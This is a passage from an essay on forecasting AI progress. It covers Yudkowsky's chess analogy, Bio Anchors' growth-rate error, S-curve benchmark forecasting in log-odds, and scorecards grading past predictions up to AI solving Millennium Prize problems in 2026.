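Yudkowsky answers that better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. In his 2025 short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a character called Tessa argues that inventors have often had an idea a decade or more after the necessary tools existed, and that today's AI algorithms would have done useful things even on the computers of 2001. She also points out that biologists once had to determine a protein's shape by X-ray experiments, while the AI model AlphaFold 3 can predict it immediately. When researchers used another model to design viruses that infect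 bacteria, some of the designs worked on the first try.

These examples show that science could need far fewer experiments than it does now, but not that it could do without them. AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment, and researchers had to make the viruses to find out which ones worked. Slow experiments could therefore delay a superintelligence, but estimates of that delay based on how fast humans have done science are probably too long.

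### Whether ability is a single scale

Yudkowsky's story is mostly a reply to people who say that skill can't be measured on one scale, so no mind could be superior to a human's overall. Its main character, Mr. Humman, is a mediocre club player about to play an international master, Mr. Assi. Humman gives himself a 40% chance. Tessa points out that this would require a rating of about 2,330, far above his own.

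Humman objects that no number could summarise a player like him, since people are good at different tactics. Tessa replies that ratings work because results are mostly consistent, and that they don't require a single quantity inside a player's head. If one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. The better player might choose the better move in 90% of positions and the worse move in the rest, and these small advantages add up to a predictable result.

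When Humman says the same about superintelligence, she answers that his argument would also prove that he is no smarter than a squirrel. This is a good reply to the claim that different strengths and weaknesses make an overall advantage impossible. But it doesn't show how large an AI's advantage would be, or whether that advantage would extend to every ability that matters in a conflict.

apriiori raises a subtler problem, which is that the quality of a move depends on the opponent. A grandmaster may deliberately choose an opening that an engine considers slightly worse because the other player hasn't prepared for it. apriiori still accepts that a large rating gap usually predicts the winner. Tessa allows for something similar when she says that other masters might find Assi's weaknesses but Humman could not. The Go attacks suggest that she is a little too pessimistic, since people with the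 help of computers did find a weakness in a much stronger player.

Humman also proposes that he and Assi play as a team. He appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Tessa replies that Assi would need longer to explain a position to Humman than to find a better move himself. She worries that an economy run by superintelligent machines would likewise have no use for people, because people would slow it down and want wages.

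Humman is an easy opponent, as several readers complained. A stronger version of his view is that an AI could be far better than people on average but would still need them for a few essential tasks, perhaps including technicians to build and repair its machines. That dependence could give people some power over it, at least until it had robots that could do the same work.

### An agent's success and an industry's course

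If a superintelligence met all the conditions of the chess argument, Yudkowsky could reasonably expect it to get what it wanted, but he could not conclude that anyone will build one. The argument is about what a superhuman agent would achieve, whereas a forecast of AI progress has to predict what thousands of people with different aims will do before such an agent exists. The two are easy to confuse because both involve predicting an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it.

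Kasparov's moves all serve one aim, but the people who shape AI development have several. Anthropic and Google each want to lead, investors want profits, and governments may want both economic growth and safety. Where these aims conflict, the chess argument can't show which will win unless one side is much stronger.

But the companies all aim to make more capable models that customers will pay for. If one method stops working, someone will try another, as when reinforcement learning kept improving OpenAI's models while their pretraining loss barely changed. Rivals can copy whatever succeeds, so only one company needs to find an improvement.

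Chess engines show that a group can make progress toward a goal without a leader who plans the steps. Stockfish has thousands of contributors, and the project keeps the changes that make the engine stronger in tests, no matter who proposed them. Leela's network for rook odds went a year without improvement, but its developers made rapid progress on the search program instead. In both cases, someone could have predicted that the engine would get stronger, without knowing how.

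Stockfish's trouble with blocked positions also shows the limit of this kind of steering. The tests reward winning games, so a flaw that rarely loses a game can last for years. Competition between AI companies should similarly improve whatever customers notice and benchmarks measure, but it gives much less reason to expect progress on rare failures, or on safety where customers don't pay for it.

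The companies also depend on many of the same investors, chip factories and governments, so a financial crisis or a strict international agreement could stop them all at once. Vinge's several routes had the same weakness. Unlike a friend driving to the airport, who wants to arrive, a company may only want next year's model to be better than its rival's. Competition can make each improvement likely as long as it is profitable. It would lead to superintelligence only if improvements stayed profitable all the way there and the companies could keep finding the money and methods to make them.

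## Why names, dates and benchmark scores miss when the direction is right

A forecaster who is nearly sure that AI companies will keep making better models still can't tell what those models will be called, when they will come out, or how they will score on benchmarks. These details are hard to predict for different reasons, so a wrong name, a wrong date and a wrong score don't reflect equally badly on the forecaster.

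### Names and company decisions

Forecasters can't extrapolate a model's name from trends, because a company can change it the day before release. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, then released the public version as Claude Fable 5, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Companies also choose version numbers, though these seem more informative. Up to GPT-4, each new number in OpenAI's GPT series meant roughly a hundred times as much training computation as the one before. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong post, points out that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. A forecast of what "GPT-5" could do might therefore have failed simply because OpenAI gave the number to a model trained with less computation than people expected.

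A company can even abolish a category that people are forecasting. In a survey about 2025, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from "medium" to "high". OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories in April, so the question could not be resolved. Knowing more about AI would hardly have helped respondents foresee this. It would hardly help them predict a name either, so a wrong name is almost no evidence against the technical part of a forecast.

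### Dates: distance divided by speed

Dates do depend on technical trends, but they are very sensitive to the rate of progress. Suppose AI has to improve by $G$ orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to reach some goal, and improves by $g$ orders of magnitude a year. The wait is then

$$T = \frac{G}{g}$$

For a goal that requires a millionfold improvement, $G$ is 6. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (about 2.5-fold), reaching it takes 15 years. At 0.8 a year (about 6.3-fold), it takes 7.5 years. Two forecasters who used these rates could agree about the goal, the distance and the method, and still give dates 7.5 years apart.

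Mistakes about the distance often matter less than mistakes about annual growth, which compound every year. If the goal turns out to need ten times as much improvement as people thought, $G$ rises from 6 to 7, which adds 2.5 years at the slower rate and 1.25 at the faster one. Neither kind of mistake changes the direction, and AI still reaches the goal eventually as long as $g$ stays above zero.

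#### The Bio Anchors report

In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a much more elaborate version of this calculation in a report called Bio Anchors. She started from GPT-3, which took about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train, and estimated how fast "effective" computation would grow, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently training methods use it. To estimate how much human-level AI would need, she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. One started from the computing power of a human brain, and another was $10^{45}$ operations, an estimate of all the calculations in all animal brains during evolution. Her median date for human-level AI was 2053.

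In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander thinks most of the assumptions in Cotra's report held up well. AI did improve mainly because companies used more computation, and researchers could measure better methods as a multiplier on that computation. Cotra was pretty close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. She didn't account for companies training each model for longer, which was a smaller error.

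Cotra's big mistake was expecting training methods to become only 30% more efficient each year. Their efficiency roughly tripled each year, so effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander took these figures from John Crox, who had compared a 2023 update of her model with data from Epoch AI.

Alexander puts the total distance at about twelve orders of magnitude. Dividing that by different growth rates shows how much depends on the training methods:

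| Yearly improvement in methods | Growth in effective computation | Orders of magnitude a year | Wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (Cotra's estimate) | 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 21.6 years | 2042 |
| 68% (the study she started from) | 4.7-fold | 0.67 | 18.0 years | 2038 |
| 200% (observed) | 8.3-fold | 0.92 | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| 200%, with the smaller errors also corrected | 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 11.7 years | 2032 |

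A single division can't reproduce Cotra's 2053, because her model combined several targets and had more parts. But slow growth delays every target, and it pushed her median into the 2050s. Crox found a similar effect in Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which had a median of 2043 but gave 2030 with the observed growth rates.

Cotra's 30% came mostly from one paper by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program, halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so the paper was a poor guide to how fast the most advanced models would improve.

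She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. But her model gave human-level AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, complained that it used single numbers for key growth rates when it should have used ranges. Judging by the table, he seems to have been right. A range from 30% to 200% for training methods alone would have spread the dates over nearly a decade.

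Alexander finds this history fairly encouraging, because correcting one or two numbers produces a forecast that would still have looked prescient six years later. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the method itself was bad. It accepts that rough guesses can work when each is off by a factor of about two, because some of the errors cancel and the product of five such guesses would typically be off by a factor of only 4.6. But it argues that this fails when the forecaster doesn't understand the quantities, and that readers should have been suspicious of the rest when the brains of nematode worms dominated the evolutionary estimate.

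The worms probably had little to do with the late date, though the objection to them is reasonable. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, so removing them would barely have changed the result. The date was late because Cotra's growth rate for training methods was too low by a factor of about 2.3 a year, which compounds to more than 4,000 over ten years. A one-off error by a factor of 4.6 would move the date by only about eight months at the observed growth rate.

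Alexander's defence has a weakness too. People chose which number to correct after seeing which one was wrong, and nobody has yet confirmed the corrected date of 2030.

Yudkowsky had criticised the report for a different reason. He argued that if present methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then, so human-level AI would arrive earlier than Cotra expected. This applies Vinge's argument from several routes to a date. Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of her error, though Alexander notes that the new kind of method hasn't appeared and that the existing ones worked sooner than she expected. Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't give a date for human-level AI.

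### Scores: the steep part of an S-curve

Benchmark scores are hard to forecast because they can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a graph of the score over time is usually shaped like an S. When a benchmark is new, most of its problems are far too hard, and better models solve only a few more. Later, models become able to solve many problems at about the same time, and the score rises quickly. Near the end only a few problems are left, so the score rises slowly again.

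Forecasters can often straighten this curve by converting the score $p$ into log-odds:

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Suppose the log-odds rise by 2 a year, and a forecaster expects a score of 50% on a given date. If progress is six months ahead of schedule, the log-odds will be 1 on that date, and the score will be

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

or 73%. An error of six months has turned into an error of 23 percentage points.

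The same six months change the score much less at either end of the curve. A forecaster who expected 2% would see about 5%, and one who expected 98% would see about 99%. The score rises at a rate of $2p(1-p)$ a year, which is 50 points a year at a score of 50% but only about 4 at 2% or 98%. Seeing 5% instead of 2% might still be an important warning, because it means the steep part is coming earlier than expected.

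#### The AI Digest survey

Before 2025 began, the website AI Digest started asking people to forecast AI developments up to the end of that year. It got 421 respondents, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four fifths of those people had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Cotra came third, although she had trouble predicting a much more distant date.

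The starting scores here include OpenAI's o3 where it had set a new record:

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
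| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, which doesn't score by percentage, a model gets 0 if it leaves the starting program unchanged and 1 if it improves the program as much as a human expert did.

The Cybench forecast of 62% was 20 points too low, but only about six months too slow. The log-odds of the top score rose by 2.1 during the year, and at a steady rate the score would have passed 62% just after midyear. OSWorld's log-odds also rose by 2.1, so its forecast of 60% was only about three months too slow, though the comparison is rough because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July. SWE-bench Verified rose by only 0.5 and FrontierMath, starting from o3's score, by 0.8, so forecasters couldn't have relied on one rate for all four benchmarks.

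Respondents' explanations for their Cybench forecasts suggest other sources of error. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at cybersecurity looks dangerous. Others assumed the tasks would stay hard and didn't extrapolate the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents expected scores to climb quickly until the benchmark was nearly solved, and Epoch AI found it puzzling that the scores hadn't done so.

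The survey's largest error was about revenue and was unrelated to S-curves. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so even the correct starting figure would have led them to forecast at most about $19 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so the main error, as in Bio Anchors, was in the rate of growth.

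Respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They correctly thought that OpenAI would probably raise its own risk ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy from "low" to "medium". But they gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

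Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained the answer, compared with 77% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The benchmark figures are reasonably close to 80%, although a single surprising result can make everyone's range for that question look too narrow.

#### Forecasting FrontierMath

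The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. Early in the survey the top score was 2%, and then OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before this announcement was about 30% below the eventual result and the median afterwards was about 10% above it, so the two errors partly cancelled in the overall figure. Epoch AI's own analyst had expected the score to pass 50% and considered even 75% reasonable.

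Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, made a forecast in August 2025 that went much worse. He says he expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives two reasons for the error. He hadn't known whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those steps are 0.7 and 0.8, while going from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

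Todd made the forecast as a member of an expert panel. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's FrontierMath question covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, not 2026. He may have worked out the 2026 figure from his other answers, or misremembered the date. If the 32% was for the end of 2025, it was only about nine points too low. This doesn't affect his figure for 2030, which AI came close to more than three years early.

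He was still more optimistic than most of the panel. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the general public expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. Some experts with low forecasts thought the steep part of the S-curve was already over. But the top score they had been shown was 19%, and an S-curve from 0% to 100% is steepest at 50%, so their argument held only if scores would level off far below 100%.

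The benchmark had flaws that could have lowered the highest score a model could get. In October 2025 the best single run had scored 29%, but all the models together had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems. An audit later found errors in 42%. If all of those errors had made a right answer count as wrong, no model could have scored much above 58%. Some of the errors may not have had that effect, but some of the apparent difficulty probably came from flaws in the test.

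Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update fixed 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose across the board, and Claude Fable 5 immediately got 87% on the main set. The 40.7% and the 94% come from different versions, so the difference between them exaggerates how much the models improved. But a forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was still too low, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 50% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

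| Forecaster | Made | For | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | around the start of 2025 | end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Todd | August 2025 | end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September (new version) |
| Epoch AI | by October 2025 | first half of 2026 | 70% | 87% in June (new version) |
| Cotra | around the start of 2026 | end of 2026 | about 80% | 94% by September (new version) |

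Cotra published her forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her prediction for Epoch AI's broader index implied about 85%, and she lowered that slightly because she expected progress to slow near the top. She had more recent data than Todd, which probably helped a good deal.

Changes to a test can also leave a forecast without a result. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September* asked 143 forecasters about four benchmarks. Metaculus settled three questions and annulled the fourth, which was about FrontierMath's hardest problems.

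#### How far ahead a score is predictable

On FrontierMath, people forecast the score accurately a year ahead but badly for a date only a little later. The shape of the curve explains part of this. A forecaster starting from 24% may not know whether the log-odds will rise by 0.8 a year, as FrontierMath's did in 2025, or by 2.1, as Cybench's and OSWorld's did.

| Time ahead | Score at 0.8 a year | Score at 2.1 a year | Difference |
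|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 28% | 35% | 7 points |
| 1 year | 41% | 72% | 31 points |
| 2 years | 61% | 95% | 34 points |
| 5 years | 95% | almost 100% | 5 points |

The survey's one-year forecast was therefore far from certain to be right. A forecaster who assumed the faster rate would have missed by 31 points, but could still have been confident that models would solve nearly all the problems within five years, provided the log-odds kept rising and the test was sound. The five-year prediction is close to a broad one, since it would come true at either rate.

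### When a date is more than a detail

How much a wrong date matters depends on what people would do differently if they knew the right one. Suppose a government wants to finish a safety research programme before AI reaches the goal six orders of magnitude away. A three-year programme will finish in time whether the wait is 7.5 years or 15, so the government can start it without settling the date. A ten-year programme will finish in time only if progress is slow. To choose between the two, the government needs at least a rough probability that the wait will be longer than ten years, as well as the knowledge that AI will get there eventually.

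The 2050s date may have had this kind of effect. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says it probably worsened the policies of effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good. The post doesn't name a decision that the date changed, but someone who expected to have thirty years would have had good reason to choose slower projects than someone who expected ten.

Poor forecasts don't justify assuming there is plenty of time before human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten criticises people who noticed that Cotra's model might be wrong and concluded that they didn't need to worry. The model was wrong, but human-level AI now looks likely to come sooner than it predicted.

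A reader of the LessWrong post described a way to plan when nobody can give a useful number. In 2015 his employer asked him to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so he didn't choose one. He explained why in his report's introduction, and used the rest to describe how the market might develop and how the company should respond in each case.

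## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Several people and organisations have graded old forecasts of AI progress. If the direction is easier to predict than the details, a forecaster's broad predictions should have been more accurate than the same person's specific ones.

Todd's review of his own record comes closest to testing this. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can) by 2030. His central claim was that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models reason for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. He also gave numbers for what models could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. In October 2026 he judged that all four drivers were still working, and that about three of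 his numbers were on track and three or four were too low.

Todd made more formal forecasts in August 2025. His two misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were both far too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected a top score of 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier. For METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, he expected six hours by the end of 2026, which looked about right. Most of his fellow panellists expected three hours, which models had already reached in April. The only forecast he thinks might turn out too high is $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

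Todd's broad claim did better than his numbers, but it was also much harder to get wrong. He never said how much progress would count as a driver "working", so a strict grader in January 2026 could have said that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI, where the loss of its models had hardly changed for almost three years. The loss began falling quickly that February. The period the claim covers also has two years left.

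### Failed predictions that had the direction right

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Each prediction is meant to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Of the 69 graded from the 2018 to 2025 editions, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

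A prediction counts as a partial hit if it was right about the direction but failed a specific condition, for example by naming the wrong company. If only the direction were graded, at least 46 of the 69 predictions would pass, or 67%. Some of the misses would pass too. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. That didn't happen within a year, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The difference between the two ways of grading is especially large in the newest batch of ten predictions, which had two full hits and five partial ones.

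Removing a condition can never lower a success rate, so an increase isn't surprising. But a rise from 48% to at least 67% suggests that names, sizes and dates caused a good share of the failures. They didn't cause all of them. The forecasters consider their worst recent miss to be a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, which got the direction wrong.

They also broke down the predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions by topic. With partial hits counted as half, predictions about industry scored 75%, policy 67%, research 63%, and geopolitics and investment 38% each. These scores give at most weak support to Nardo's view that technical forecasts hold up better than political ones, because policy scored slightly higher than research and there were only four predictions about geopolitics, so changing one verdict could move that score by 25 points.

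#### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) combines broad and specific predictions. Aschenbrenner expected the computation used for the best models to grow about threefold a year, and training methods to become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these would increase effective computation about tenfold a year, or about a thousandfold in three years. He thought this made it plausible that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. They would then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would soon follow. He also expected a race with China, and an AGI project run by the US government by 2027 or 2028.

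*How did Leopold do?* (March 2026) graded Aschenbrenner's essay, with Anthropic's Claude doing most of the analysis. Investment and the efficiency of training methods were ahead of his predictions, and benchmark scores had broadly met them. The government's response was behind, although his deadline for a government project hadn't passed. A reader of the post then built a separate scorecard and rated three predictions as on track, two as open and one as wrong.

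Aschenbrenner's wrong prediction was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade. It failed even though it contained no company, date or number. The reader put the best Chinese open models only about three to six months behind the leaders. The mistake matters because Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their secrets, which he thought would give them a lasting advantage. That advantage is much smaller if competitors can download something nearly as good a few months later. But the reader wondered whether "wrong" was too strong, since some of the Chinese models may owe part of their ability to copying the outputs of American ones.

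Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast shows how quickly a grade can go out of date. He predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* counted the forecast as a shortfall because the highest figure it found in March was $60 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annual revenue rate of $100 billion. If the prediction was about the industry rather than a single company, it came true almost exactly on time.

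His broader prediction of an arms race with China is harder to settle. *How did Leopold do?* judged that competition had intensified as he predicted. Two commenters questioned this, though they mostly disagreed with it about what would count as a race, not about the facts. One saw no evidence of a race at all, and the other pointed out that China's government was delaying imports of the chips its AI companies wanted.

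### Who was too slow and who was too fast

The largest test of this kind began shortly before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part from June to October 2022, forecasting risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields and others were *superforecasters*, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

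The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
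| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the actual outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the questions all depended on how quickly language models would improve. If we count them as a single question, the outcome was only about two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts, the range of the ratios on the individual questions.

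Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters evidently made up for their weaker AI forecasts on other topics, including green technology. Both groups expected green technology to develop faster than it did, but the superforecasters were less optimistic. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Machines captured about a thirtieth as much carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters expected, and about a sixtieth as much as the experts expected. Superforecasters may therefore generally expect less change, which helped them with climate technology and hurt them with AI.

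The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. The median forecast on each question was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This supports forecasters who rely on extrapolation, though many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which are easy to forecast with such rules.

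Todd found the same order among forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed that figure by July. Todd thinks only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. In his view, someone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

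Other graders have given company leaders lower marks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the public predictions about AI that the Ledger considers the loudest, and only one of the five settled by September 2026 came true. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk of xAI predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

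In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus points out that Musk has since made a similar prediction, that AI will be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Musk made the earlier prediction in April 2024, about 20 months before its deadline. If the new date is right, the wait from April 2024 will have been about 44 months, a little over twice as long. That would be within Todd's allowance of up to three times, which runs until about April 2029.

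Whether forecasters were too slow also depends on what they were forecasting. Todd's examples of forecasts that were too slow are mostly about benchmarks and revenue, while Naam finds that forecasts were too fast for real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania considers the prediction that AI would get much better very quickly clearly correct, but he sees little evidence so far for the prediction that it would transform the world. Todd at least partly agrees on the second point. He and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

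#### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who began studying AI in 1976, published a list of sceptical, dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to grade the list every year until 2050. In most entries, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or not in his lifetime.

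In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that he had done pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall. He had thought 2025 was the earliest that anyone might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, and nobody had come close by 2026. He had also expected companies to be selling conversational agents with long-term memory by 2025, and judged that they weren't.

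Brooks's most interesting prediction about AI was that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from already published research. He counts ChatGPT and other language models as fulfilling it, since they took off in 2023 and the key paper had appeared in 2017, but he says he had no idea it would be language models. In Brooks (2019), a reader asked which papers he had in mind, and he replied that nobody could know which line of research would succeed. He compared this to evolution, where we can predict that creatures will adapt to their surroundings but not what form they will take.

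Brooks's prediction is very close to the claim that people can predict the direction of AI progress but not its path, so it would be a good example if it had clearly come true. He was right that something big would arrive, and roughly when. But language models are a product of deep learning, so a strict grader could say that nothing "beyond deep learning" had appeared and that the broad part of his prediction had failed.

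His other successes were also easier than they look, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would operate in 50 large American cities no earlier than 2028, which will be true even if they do so in 2060 or never. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he declared seven predictions, including this one, correct before their dates had arrived. Waymo, the largest operator, operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He counted taxis that get help from remote human operators, which made his prediction more likely to fail. He was also probably right that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, since their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

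Brooks now plans to focus on five "directional" predictions for the ten years to 2036. He predicts whether certain things will happen in that decade, but not when. One prediction is that robot hands in actual use will remain far less dexterous than human hands.

#### Ranges that cannot all be right

A forecaster can also be too sure of an answer, whether it turns out too high or too low. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers about 30 questions. Half of the questions ask for a range that the reader is 90% sure will contain the answer. He will send participants their results each January from 2026 to 2030.

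Comparing such ranges can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the answers. If one reader is 90% sure that a score will be between 20 and 40, and another is 90% sure it will be between 60 and 80, at least one of them will be wrong. When readers split evenly between two ranges that don't overlap, at most half of their ranges can contain the answer, whereas about nine in ten would if the readers were well calibrated.

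### Mathematics

The largest known failure of AI forecasting concerns mathematics. Since 2016 AI Impacts, which published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has asked people who publish at leading AI venues when they expect AI to reach various milestones. In its December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

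In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, 21 months after a survey that had implied a wait of about 30 years. The model took 88 hours. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 6 October that its agents had solved at least 372 other open problems, about 9% of the 4,000 it had given them. The average solution took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models.

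The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. They wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems and hasn't released data on which ones its agents failed to solve, so its figures don't show how much of mathematics AI can now do. It published computer-checkable code for 127 of the solved problems and the agents' internal reasoning for ten. The Hindustan Times reports that after the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems as benchmarks could close off lines of research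 without producing new understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. A forecaster who predicted that AI would solve many hard problems was right, but a prediction that it would deepen mathematicians' understanding might still prove wrong.

#### Whether people missed the direction

The median of 2054 was off by nearly three decades. That is hard to call a detail, even if researchers got the direction right by expecting AI to solve such a problem eventually. Anyone who had used the survey to decide what to study, or to plan a career in mathematics, would have assumed that people would go on making the major discoveries for another generation.

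Forecasters in 2025 were mostly less pessimistic, but few expected a result so soon. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The median member of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel's experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, because it requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review. The median date given by its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

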